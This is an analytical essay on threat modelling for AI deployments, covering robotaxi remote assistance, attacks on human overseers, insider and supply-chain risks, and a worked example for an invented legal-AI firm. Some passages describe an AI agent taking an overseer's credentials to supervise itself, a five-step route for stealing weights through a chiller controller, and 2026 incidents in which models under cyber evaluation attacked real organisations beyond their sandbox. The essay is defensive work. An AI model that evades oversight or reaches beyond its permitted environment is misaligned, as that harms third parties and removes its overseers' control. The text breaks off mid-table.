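San Francisco's emergency services had another way to reach Waymo, a telephone hotline for first responders. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told the self-driving companies to avoid the area. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews.

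The same power cut overloaded both remote assistance, which helps an uncertain car, and the hotline, which helps a firefighter whose way a car is blocking, although the two look like separate safeguards. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in remote assistance requests had slowed both hotline answers and responses to cars. This was a common-cause failure like the one that stopped the generators in London, except that the shared resource was people's time.

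The hotline had failed before the outage. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and that the problem continued until the mayor sent a text message. The company called the outage a novel challenge, which may be true of its scale.

When the remote staff and the hotline didn't respond in time, police and firefighters became the backup. SFMTA counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo was aware of two. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the head of the city's emergency department told the hearing her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo doesn't employ these people or set their priorities, but they were part of the system that evening for the claim "our cars do not block emergency vehicles", because in some cases the road stayed blocked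 until they acted.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Whether the system failed therefore depends on where its boundary is drawn. A car that stopped and asked for help was doing what its designers intended, but the cars, remote staff and queue together stopped working properly at about 5 p.m.

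The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests may also be inadequate. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered their requests mattered. Helping the car at the back of a line first achieves nothing if the car in front can't move. A company that treats each car independently could easily miss this, and adding staff would only partly solve the problem.

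Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change is probably better because it reduces the dependence on people instead of just giving earlier warning of a queue, but it only applies to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others blocked streets afterwards, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). This time the mayor blamed the cars' difficulty with crowds and heavy traffic.

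### Advice that a car acts on

Waymo describes its remote workers as advisers. They don't watch the cars continuously, and the car can use or reject their suggestions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the Event Response Team, a specialist group based in the United States, could move a stopped car. Senator Markey's office found that Tesla's remote staff have more control and can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

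The distinction between advising a car remotely and driving it remotely matters for security, because someone who stole an adviser's password could do less than someone who stole a driver's. It matters less when the car acts on the advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to preliminary information in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

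Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it, and set off again only after the remote worker gave the wrong answer. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the worker had a US driving licence, since Waymo's overseas staff need only a local one. The worker's location makes the lack of a US licence a less likely explanation, and a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented this error.

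For the claim "the car stops for school buses", the worker in Michigan is therefore part of the system. The wording of the question and the video on the worker's screen are also part of it, because either could have led an attentive person to the wrong answer.

### Attacks on the people who supervise

Remote staff can also be a target for attackers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies threat modelling to the people who monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. It treats oversight as if it were a computer application and starts by mapping what information passes between its parts in a data-flow diagram.

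The diagram has six parts. Three are external: the users, the overseers' superiors, and an advisory board that issues guidelines. The other three are the AI system, the overseers, and their software. Users send inputs to the AI system and can report problems to the overseers. The AI system sends operating data to the overseers, who feed it into their software and get decision support back. The overseers can then intervene, for instance by correcting the model's parameters or shutting the system down. They also report to their superiors and take instructions from them.

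The researchers draw the overseers as a process, a symbol that normally stands for software, because overseers take an active part in how the application works. They place a trust boundary between users and the AI system, and others between the overseers and the users, the AI system, the superiors and the board, but none between the overseers and their own software. Omitting that boundary seems to assume too much trust for many real systems, where another company may supply the software or a second AI model may write the summaries that overseers read. The researchers expect practitioners to add such details in lower-level diagrams.

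They then list what an attacker might damage. Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, the list includes four conditions for effective oversight taken from earlier research. Overseers must understand the AI system, have the power to affect it, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Different attacks remove different conditions:

| Attack | Condition that fails |
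|---|---|
| Tricking an overseer into revealing a password | Control, because the attacker now acts in the overseer's name |
| Altering the model, or hiding instructions in its inputs | Understanding, because the AI system no longer behaves as overseers expect |
| Flooding the overseers' network with traffic | Power, because commands can't get through |
| Bribery | Intention |
| Threats | Control |

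The AI system can also be the attacker. An AI agent with poorly secured tools might find an overseer's credentials and use them to act as its own supervisor, and its decisions would then be recorded as a human's.

Physical access makes several of these attacks easier. In the researchers' example, an AI system at an eye clinic suggests diagnoses from retinal scans, and doctors check the suggestions. The researchers count the scanner's hardware as part of the AI system, and arguably the storage for its images too. The doctor's desktop computer is often in the consulting room, where a patient left alone could plug in a device that looks like a USB stick but types commands like a keyboard. An attacker could also disable the clinic's network while the scanner kept working, so that examinations continued without effective oversight.

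Ditz and colleagues propose six general countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, filtering of network traffic, better records of what the system contains, training for overseers, and simulated attacks. The training covers phishing, bribery and coercion, including how to report a threat safely. None of the six requires a second person to approve an intervention. Such a requirement would be sensible where a bribed overseer could do serious harm, although it would slow an emergency shutdown.

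The study catalogues possible attacks but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Its method is also designed to identify attackers, so it could miss an evening like the one in San Francisco, when remote staff became much less able to help because too many cars needed them. Filtering out malicious traffic would not have shortened the queue of requests, since all of them were genuine.

### One edit to a system prompt

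An insider can affect far more users than an overseer who gives one wrong answer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

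A check of the model's weights would have found nothing wrong, because the change was in the standing instructions. The claim "Grok gives the answers xAI intended" depended on everyone who could edit those instructions and everyone who could switch off or bypass the review. Counting only the people with official permission would have missed the way the change was made.

### Staff who carry data out

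Users can make a claim about a system false without changing the system. "Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) studied it at Australian companies and public bodies that run communications, energy, and water and sewerage services. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 people from 27 organisations, mostly executives and senior managers. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Three researchers coded six interviews together to agree on a method, then divided up the rest.

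Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. An interviewee at another organisation guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used such tools. Staff mostly used them to draft documents, look up regulations and write code. They had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and commercially confidential material to public chatbots. One organisation's leak-detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees described the incidents as minor and the staff as well-meaning.

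Approved tools also caused trouble when suppliers switched on new AI features that nobody in the organisation had assessed. In one example, an AI analysis revealed a colleague's pay, which the AI had inferred by combining data the user was allowed to see. Nobody could have predicted this from a list of who can read which file.

The researchers define an "assurance boundary" around the systems, procedures and controls that keep data flows and decisions observable and open to audit. They describe three ways of crossing it: staff use a public chatbot, an approved tool gains an ability nobody has reviewed, or a technically skilled employee privately sets up an AI system. Shadow AI is outside this boundary because the organisation cannot see it, but the organisation's claims still depend on it. For example, an employee's own phone is outside the assurance boundary, but it is part of the system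 for the claim "our engineering drawings stay on our network", because the employee can photograph a screen and upload the picture.

Blocking the tools can widen that gap. Several interviewees expected a ban to push staff onto personal devices, where the organisation would see nothing, and most organisations preferred to monitor use and offer an approved alternative. That approach is reasonable when the aim is to reduce how much data leaves, but it can't support a claim that no data leaves.

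The evidence is good on whether the practice exists and how it happens, but weak on how common it is. Senior managers were describing behaviour that staff have reasons to hide from them, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed local practices. The same weakness affects the most reassuring finding, that nobody reported unapproved AI agents acting on their own. Some of the managers who reported none came from organisations where people had built private AI tools that came to light only when their builders wanted to share them.

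A developer's own staff can also carry data between machines that aren't networked together. Suppose a model runs on machines with no internet connection, and an engineer copies its code onto a connected laptop to test it. The engineer then links the machines to the laptop, even though a network diagram would correctly show no cable between them.

### Should people count as components?

There is a reasonable argument for not counting people as parts of the system. Engineers can rate a pump's flow and test it until it fails, but a remote worker has no equivalent rating and may answer the same question differently at the end of a long shift. Unlike a pump, a person can also refuse an improper instruction and is responsible for what they do. Two of the conditions in the oversight study, control over one's own actions and the right intentions, make sense only for someone with a will of their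 own. Calling a person a component could excuse them too easily, or help a company pass off its own poor planning as "human error". It might also encourage employers to monitor their staff as closely as they monitor their servers.

These are good reasons not to treat people like equipment, but a claim about the system can still depend on them. If a car stays in a junction until a remote worker answers its request, any promise about junctions depends on that worker and should include that condition. "Our cars can cross junctions with dark traffic lights" would become "our cars can cross junctions with dark traffic lights, provided that a remote worker answers a car's request within a minute." A regulator can then ask how many workers are on duty, how many requests they can handle, and what the car does if nobody answers within a minute.

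A company can specify all of this for a role, whoever fills it. It can limit what an account can change, require a second approval, and measure response times on bad days as well as average ones. It doesn't need to assess the worker's character or do much monitoring beyond keeping a log of decisions.

Placing people inside the boundary also doesn't settle who is to blame. The worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer, but the company chose to let one answer override the car's initial caution. In San Francisco, individual workers may have answered as fast as they could, but managers decided how many of them were on duty. Leveson's maps of control include managers for this reason.

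Sometimes the better solution is to stop depending on the person. Self-driving engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a car should reach when it can't continue, such as parked at the side of the road. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach such a state if they can't contact remote staff in time. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what qualifies, and that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims. If the car reliably moved out of the way before asking for help, the remote worker would not be part of the system for the claim "our cars do not block junctions". The ambulance could get past, though the passengers might still have a long wait.

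## Writing the threat model: a worked example

A threat model covers the machines, the building, the cloud software and the people in one document and links them to particular claims. The example here is Pellworth, an invented company with 40 employees, which sells law firms an assistant that drafts contracts.

Pellworth builds the assistant on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Pellworth also trained an adapter of about 200 megabytes on contracts that its first customers supplied in confidence. The assistant takes in and returns text, and has no tools. It runs on whole GPU servers that Pellworth rents from a provider. The provider leases its hall from a landlord, who pays a contractor to maintain the chillers. Customers' requests arrive through a gateway that Pellworth runs at a second cloud company.

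### Stating the claims

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, apply Leveson's approach to an AI data centre that a hostile state wants to attack. Their strategy starts with goals and losses rather than with the attackers, where many people would begin. They class starting from threats as tactics.

All three parts of Pellworth's first draft need revision: "The weights stay secret, the outputs are unaltered, and we can stop the service within five minutes."

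The base model's weights are already public, so only the adapter is secret. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once anyone can download it.

After this correction, Pellworth can also no longer count on file size as a defence. RAND assumes that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, and Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to copy a terabyte but only 3 minutes 20 seconds to copy the adapter.

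"Unaltered" needs a point of comparison. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two proper answers to the same question can differ. For stopping, Pellworth has to say when the five minutes begin and whether a half-finished answer may still reach the customer. The final versions are:

- **Secrecy:** "Nobody outside Pellworth can copy the adapter."
- **Answers:** "Customers receive only answers produced by the model, adapter and system prompt we released."
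- **Stopping:** "Within five minutes of deciding to, our duty engineer can stop all answers reaching customers, including those under way."

The stopping claim leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem, which could be much longer than five minutes.

### Listing the parts and drawing the flows

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. Pellworth's GPU servers belong to computing, its adapter to storage, its gateway to access, and its control plane to management. The chiller controller has no zone, because the draft leaves the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. Pellworth would therefore miss the controller if it used the zones as its checklist.

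Pellworth also searches for stored copies of the adapter and finds one an engineer left in a test account a year ago. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate way to steal weights, because strong security on the main copy doesn't protect the others.

Next, Pellworth draws lines between the parts, with data and commands in different colours, and notes what travels along each line, which end opens the connection, and what else the connection would permit. The last of these matters for the GPU provider's monitoring server, which collects temperatures from the landlord's chiller controller and from the management controllers on the GPU servers. It reads the GPU servers' temperatures by logging in to the management controllers with an account that can also restart and reprogram the servers. A drawing of data alone would miss this, because it would show only two arrows pointing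 at the monitoring server.

The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users, model owners and the data centre's operator all need protection from one another. Pellworth's map adds a landlord and a cooling contractor. It marks a trust boundary wherever a line passes from one company to another. It also marks one inside the GPU provider, between the monitoring server and the management controllers, because the monitoring server accepts data from a network that somebody else runs, although the provider owns both.

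### How strong an attacker?

RAND's 2024 report is still the usual starting point for describing attackers. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class. A defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack.

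| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

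The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an attacker who can bribe a technician doesn't need to find unpatched software.

Much of the later work concerns the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, describes the attacker as roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND had covered only theft and imitation of the weights. The task force also aims to protect integrity and availability, and it covers research code and the data going into and out of the models.

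In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) described SL5 facilities that "can be built today with proven technologies". The newer proposal is for purpose-built sites that run trained models, mainly for national security and emergency response, so it doesn't show that an ordinary commercial service could reach SL5 by buying better equipment.

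Companies like Pellworth have had less guidance. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and called for one in phases, beginning with current best practice. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included one talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the task force's SL5 draft.

Pellworth chooses the attackers that SL3 covers, which are outside criminals and any single dishonest person at any of the companies involved. It leaves out states, insiders who work together, and the GPU provider acting dishonestly as a company. For its claims about answers and stopping, it adds equipment faults and honest mistakes, which the SL3 report doesn't list because it is about theft.

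### Assumptions and their owners

Pellworth records four assumptions, each with an owner and an expiry date:

- **The GPU provider is honest as a company.** The owner is the chief executive, who signed the contract.
- **Customers can reach the assistant only through the gateway.** The head of engineering owns this one and tests it every month by trying to connect to the servers directly.
- **Imitation doesn't count as copying.** A customer could train a rival model on the assistant's answers. RAND treats this as a form of theft, but Pellworth can't prevent it while selling answers, so the head of product has to explain the limit to customers.
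- **The public model is sound.** The owner is the engineer who downloads it.

The last assumption is harder to check than it seems. Pellworth compresses the public model by storing its weights less precisely, to fit it on fewer GPUs. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this kind of compression itself triggers malicious behaviour. The downloaded file can therefore match its published checksum and pass Pellworth's tests but still misbehave once compressed, so the engineer has to test the compressed version.

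Every component also needs an owner, including those that belong to other companies. For these, the owner is someone at Pellworth whose job is to ask questions about them and keep the answers.

### Three claims, three boundaries

Pellworth can now apply the earlier test, under which a component is inside for a claim if a change the threat model allows could make that claim false. "Inside" means only that somebody has to check the component, which may turn out to be secure.

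| Component | Adapter stays secret | Answers unaltered | Stopped within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base weights | Outside: anyone can download them | Inside: an altered copy changes the answers | Outside: play no part in stopping |
| Adapter | Inside: it is the secret | Inside: shapes every answer | Outside: plays no part in stopping |
| Forgotten test copy of the adapter | Inside: as useful to a thief as the original | Outside: the service never loads it | Outside: serves no customers |
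| System prompt | Outside: contains no weights | Inside: one edit changes every answer | Outside: plays no part in stopping |
| Gateway | Outside: carries only text and can't log in to the servers | Inside: could rewrite answers on their way out | Inside: the engineer stops the service by closing it |
| GPU servers | Inside: hold the adapter in memory | Inside: compute the answers | Outside: can't reach customers through a closed gateway |
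| Package mirror | Inside: an altered library could copy the adapter | Inside: an altered library could change answers | Outside: supplies only the GPU servers |
| Control plane | Inside: holds the key that decrypts the adapter | Inside: could start altered software | Outside: a copy it restarts has no customers |
| Management controllers | Inside: can reprogram the servers | Inside: can reprogram the servers | Outside: can't reopen the gateway |
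| Monitoring server | Inside: can log in to the management controllers | Inside: by the same route | Outside: has no connection to the gateway |
| Chiller controller | Inside: connects to the monitoring server | Inside: by the same route | Outside: overheating could only stop the service sooner |
| Login service | Inside: could admit a thief to the storage | Inside: could let an outsider edit the system prompt | Inside: the engineer needs it to close the gateway |
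| Duty engineer | Outside: the account can only open and close the gateway | Outside: same limit | Inside: has to carry out the stop |

Nine of the thirteen components are inside the boundary for secrecy, eleven for answers and three for stopping. Each list has at least one entry that the other two lack: the forgotten copy for secrecy, the base weights and system prompt for answers, and the duty engineer for stopping. The login service is the only component on all three lists, so Pellworth should probably examine it first. Pellworth should also give the duty engineer a separate emergency login, so that a failure like the one that locked out AWS's customers can't leave the assistant running.

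The GPU servers belong inside the boundary for the answers claim even if there is no attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip makes a calculation error without reporting it. Such an error could change a figure in a contract.

The control plane and the management controllers can both restart a model, but they are outside the boundary for stopping. Pellworth's claim is about whether answers reach customers, and the gateway those answers pass through is at another company. Moving the gateway onto the rented servers would save money, but it would put both components inside that boundary.

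Thiergart and colleagues also base the building's requirements on the claim. Their draft draws on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but which rules apply depends on whether the operator is worried mainly about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

### The chiller controller that no team owns

A criminal who wants the adapter could get to it through the cooling system in five steps:

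1. The attacker steals the password that the cooling contractor uses for remote maintenance.
2. With it, the attacker logs in to the chiller controller on the landlord's network.
3. When the GPU provider's monitoring server requests the coolant temperature, the controller sends back a malformed reading that exploits a bug and runs the attacker's code on the monitoring server.
4. The code uses the monitoring server's account to log in to a management controller and restarts a GPU server with altered software.
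5. The control plane supplies the restarted server with the key to the adapter, and the altered software sends out 200 megabytes.

This attack is invented, but the known flaws in Trane's cooling controller and AMI's management controllers make its second and fourth steps plausible. The third step is the most speculative because it needs a suitable bug in the monitoring software.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that operational technology becomes more relevant once an operator worries about sophisticated state attackers. That is sensible in general, but in Pellworth's case a criminal with a stolen password and one software bug might be enough.

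Each company could have a competent threat model and still miss this route, because every component has an owner but no one is responsible for the route between them. The contractor is concerned with keeping the building cool. The landlord has no weights to protect, and its worst case is a warm hall and an angry tenant. The GPU provider's security team has listed the monitoring server as a low-priority tool that only reads temperatures. Pellworth's engineers have never heard of it.

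Pellworth should own the threat because its customers rely on the claim, but it can't make the repair because the monitoring server belongs to the provider. One option is a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, which RAND also uses in its 2026 design. The provider would place it between the management controllers and the monitoring server, so temperatures could come out but commands couldn't go in. The provider would also need a small collector on the inner side to request the readings, and staff could no longer restart servers from the monitoring screen. The monitoring server and the chiller controller would then move outside the boundary for secrecy and answers, provided there is no other route. The diode would still let data out, so a server an attacker had taken over some other way might be able to leak the adapter through it.

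The provider may refuse. Anthropic requires the partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, penetration tests and protection against insiders. A customer with 40 employees can request the same but has little power to insist. If the provider won't act, Pellworth has to change the claim to "Nobody outside Pellworth can copy the adapter, provided that nobody breaks in through the building's cooling system." Few salespeople would want to present that qualified claim, which might help get the diode funded.

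The most obvious thing a chiller controller can do is overheat the servers and interrupt the service, and none of the three claims covers that. Law firms with a deadline may care more about that than about the adapter, and would need a fourth claim.

### Claims that are true on paper

It would be easier for Pellworth to add the line "Building systems are out of scope." The route from the chiller controller to the adapter would still exist, but a theft by that route would no longer contradict anything Pellworth had promised. An auditor could inspect every component still in scope and truthfully report that the claim holds.

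Published documents contain exclusions of this kind, usually for good reasons. Guo and Tomlinson state theirs on the first page and mention that attacks on power and cooling can shut down a service. But they use "AI data center" as another name for the computing part they cover. If a supplier advertises that it follows NIST's guidance on AI data centre security, a customer could easily assume that the guidance covers cooling.

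RAND didn't set out to establish whether anyone could alter the model's answers, so a company could truthfully advertise that it meets every SL3 measure while leaving that question open. Thiergart and colleagues leave out defences specific to one type of attacker, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the system. They name this threat, expect their other defences to cover much of it, and plan to address it more directly in later versions.

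Excluding a type of attacker is usually safer than excluding a component. If Pellworth excludes state attackers, it still has to check the chiller controller against criminals, but if it excludes building systems, even the weakest attacker can use them.

### How Anthropic's standard treats insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In a footnote to the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and put only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope.

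The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The footnote now limits the commitment to mitigating "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". People who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, count as "sophisticated" and are out of scope. The label depends on access rather than skill, so even a careless engineer who can request an hour's access is a sophisticated insider.

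The main text didn't change and still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. Anthropic (2026) calls the new wording "a minor revision". Whether it is minor depends on how many employees have or can request this access. The exclusion is large if most of the technical staff qualify, but the policy doesn't give a number or explain what "process" covers.

Anthropic gives two reasons, one for each danger that ASL-3 is meant to address. The first danger is that many people without expertise use a model to help make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic argues that these people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating its safeguards, than through theft. It adds that the few employees capable of stealing the weights don't significantly affect the risk. The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the point about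 the small number of employees is weaker, because one thief can publish the weights for everyone. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024.

The second danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argues that the threat from such a model is generally sabotage by the AI inside the company, and sabotage doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. A rival or a state might also want the model for its own research, and Thiergart and colleagues base their whole standard on the incentive to steal models that automate research.

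There is also the practical objection that criminal hackers, who are still in scope, routinely take over the accounts of people with access. Many defences work equally well against the thief and the real account holder, which is why RAND expects measures against insiders at SL3 to stop impostors too. RAND leaves insiders out at SL2 but calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". The revised ASL-3 falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in how it treats insiders.

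Anthropic's practice seems stricter than its promise. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission is temporary. These controls protect against many of the insiders whom the standard excludes. The timing of the change raises the suspicion that Anthropic adjusted the standard to match what it had already built, but the published documents aren't enough to tell whether it did.

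Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, brought privileged insiders back into consideration. It recommends that developers of AI that could greatly accelerate research show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone. It does plan to keep records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff.

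### The case for leaving attackers out

RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether any defence could stop the strongest states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a state's top-priority operation. If the pessimists are right, a company must either exclude such operations from its threat model or make no security claim at all. RAND defines even SL5 only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

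Protection also has to be proportionate to what it protects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked on security. The same share of Pellworth's staff would be two people, and they couldn't build eight independent layers of defence around an adapter that drafts contracts. If they tried, they would probably do the basic security work worse.

A stated limit is more honest than a promise of "industry-leading security", which is too vague to check or break and can be weakened without changing its wording. Anthropic's footnote is a good example, despite its faults, because outsiders could compare two versions, see who had dropped out of scope, and argue with the reasons.

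The exclusion has to appear beside the claim, not in a footnote that most readers will skip. The reason given for it should concern the harm, since "this would be difficult to prevent" explains the company's problem but not why a customer should accept the risk. It should also state how much is excluded, such as "11 of our 40 employees can request access to the adapter." Pellworth's customers supplied the contracts and would suffer if the adapter leaked, so they should see the exclusions before they sign.

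### When to redraw the boundary

A threat model describes one arrangement on one date. Pellworth therefore lists the events that should reopen it.

A **new supplier** is the easiest to miss, because another company may have hired it. If the landlord changes cooling contractors, the new one will bring its own laptops, passwords and remote connection. Pellworth has no contract with the landlord or the contractor and will hear about the change only if its agreement with the GPU provider requires notice.

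**Tool access** would change the stopping claim. If Pellworth let the assistant send emails and file documents with courts, closing the gateway would no longer be enough, because a job that had already started could keep sending emails. The claim would have to become "the assistant stops acting within five minutes", and the boundary would have to include the GPU servers, the control plane and the management controllers. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among a data centre's possible insiders, so the assistant would also belong on Pellworth's list of attackers.

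A **more capable model** changes what an attacker could gain and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified if its performance gain was equivalent to four times as much training compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of getting better results from a model had accumulated. The policy counted those improvements because they can make a model more capable without a new training run. The 2026 policy instead requires a risk report every three to six months.

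In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Pellworth's decision to plan for criminals but not states could therefore become outdated even if its own model never changes, because criminals may gain abilities that only states have now.

After a **move of site**, all the assumptions about the old building no longer apply, including those about the landlord, the doors and the cables between networks. Adding a second site counts too. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on the long-distance links between data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues confine each isolated area for the most sensitive weights to a single facility.

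Pellworth also reviews the whole document once a year, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required for its ASL-3 safeguards, in case a change has gone unnoticed. The security team is unlikely to be the first to hear of any of these events. The office manager learns about a move, the product team decides on tools, and whoever handles contracts is notified of a new cooling contractor. Each trigger therefore needs to be on the checklist of the person who learns of it first.

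## Checking a claim of containment

Pellworth's assistant only takes in and returns text, so none of the claims about it concerned what it might do to other people's computers. A model that can run commands needs a claim of containment, usually about a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment for running a model or program. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that models under test had acted on real systems outside the test.

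Three lines ought to coincide in a contained system:

- what the model's instructions allow it to touch (the told reach)
- what the people running it think it can connect to (the believed reach)
- what it can in fact connect to (the actual reach)

Containment depends on the third. The first two are easier to check, because anyone can read a prompt or ask a colleague, but the incidents of 2026 show that they are poor evidence about the third.

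### A closed network that was open

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester gives a model a made-up scenario and asks it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Before releasing a model, developers use these exercises to measure how well it can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises run in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The environment had internet access, but neither company knew this, and Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without it. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

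Anthropic discovered this by reviewing old records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything.

The review covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, so if Anthropic was wrong about which runs those were, the review could miss the evidence of the mistake. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and their transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

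Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is better evidence than the first review because it didn't rely on a list of connected environments. However, it did rely on Claude's judgement of the transcripts, and milder cases may remain.

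Other developers had used the same contractor. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment and exploited a real website. Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026). In September, Google confirmed three cases from May that it had known about since July, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents. This was another common-cause failure, because four developers with separate safety staff all depended on how one small company had set up its machines.

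Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, in which the made-up company had the same name as a real domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario and the fourth involved a different challenge. Anyone deciding what to recheck needs to know which account is right, because a fault in the shared environment would cast doubt on every exercise that ran there, whereas a fault in one scenario would need only one repair.

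### An internet connection left open on purpose

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. In late July it tested seven models on two ranges in a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, some directed at real people and organisations.

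In this case, AISI knew the internet was open, so the models' actual reach matched what AISI believed it to be. But its instructions to the models were incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. The internet was on neither list, and the prompt didn't explain how the models could use it. AISI meant the connection for fetching tools and didn't anticipate that a model would use it to act on real people.

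| | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Told reach | No internet access, but no limits on where to look for the flag | Range networks allowed, several systems forbidden, use of the internet left open |
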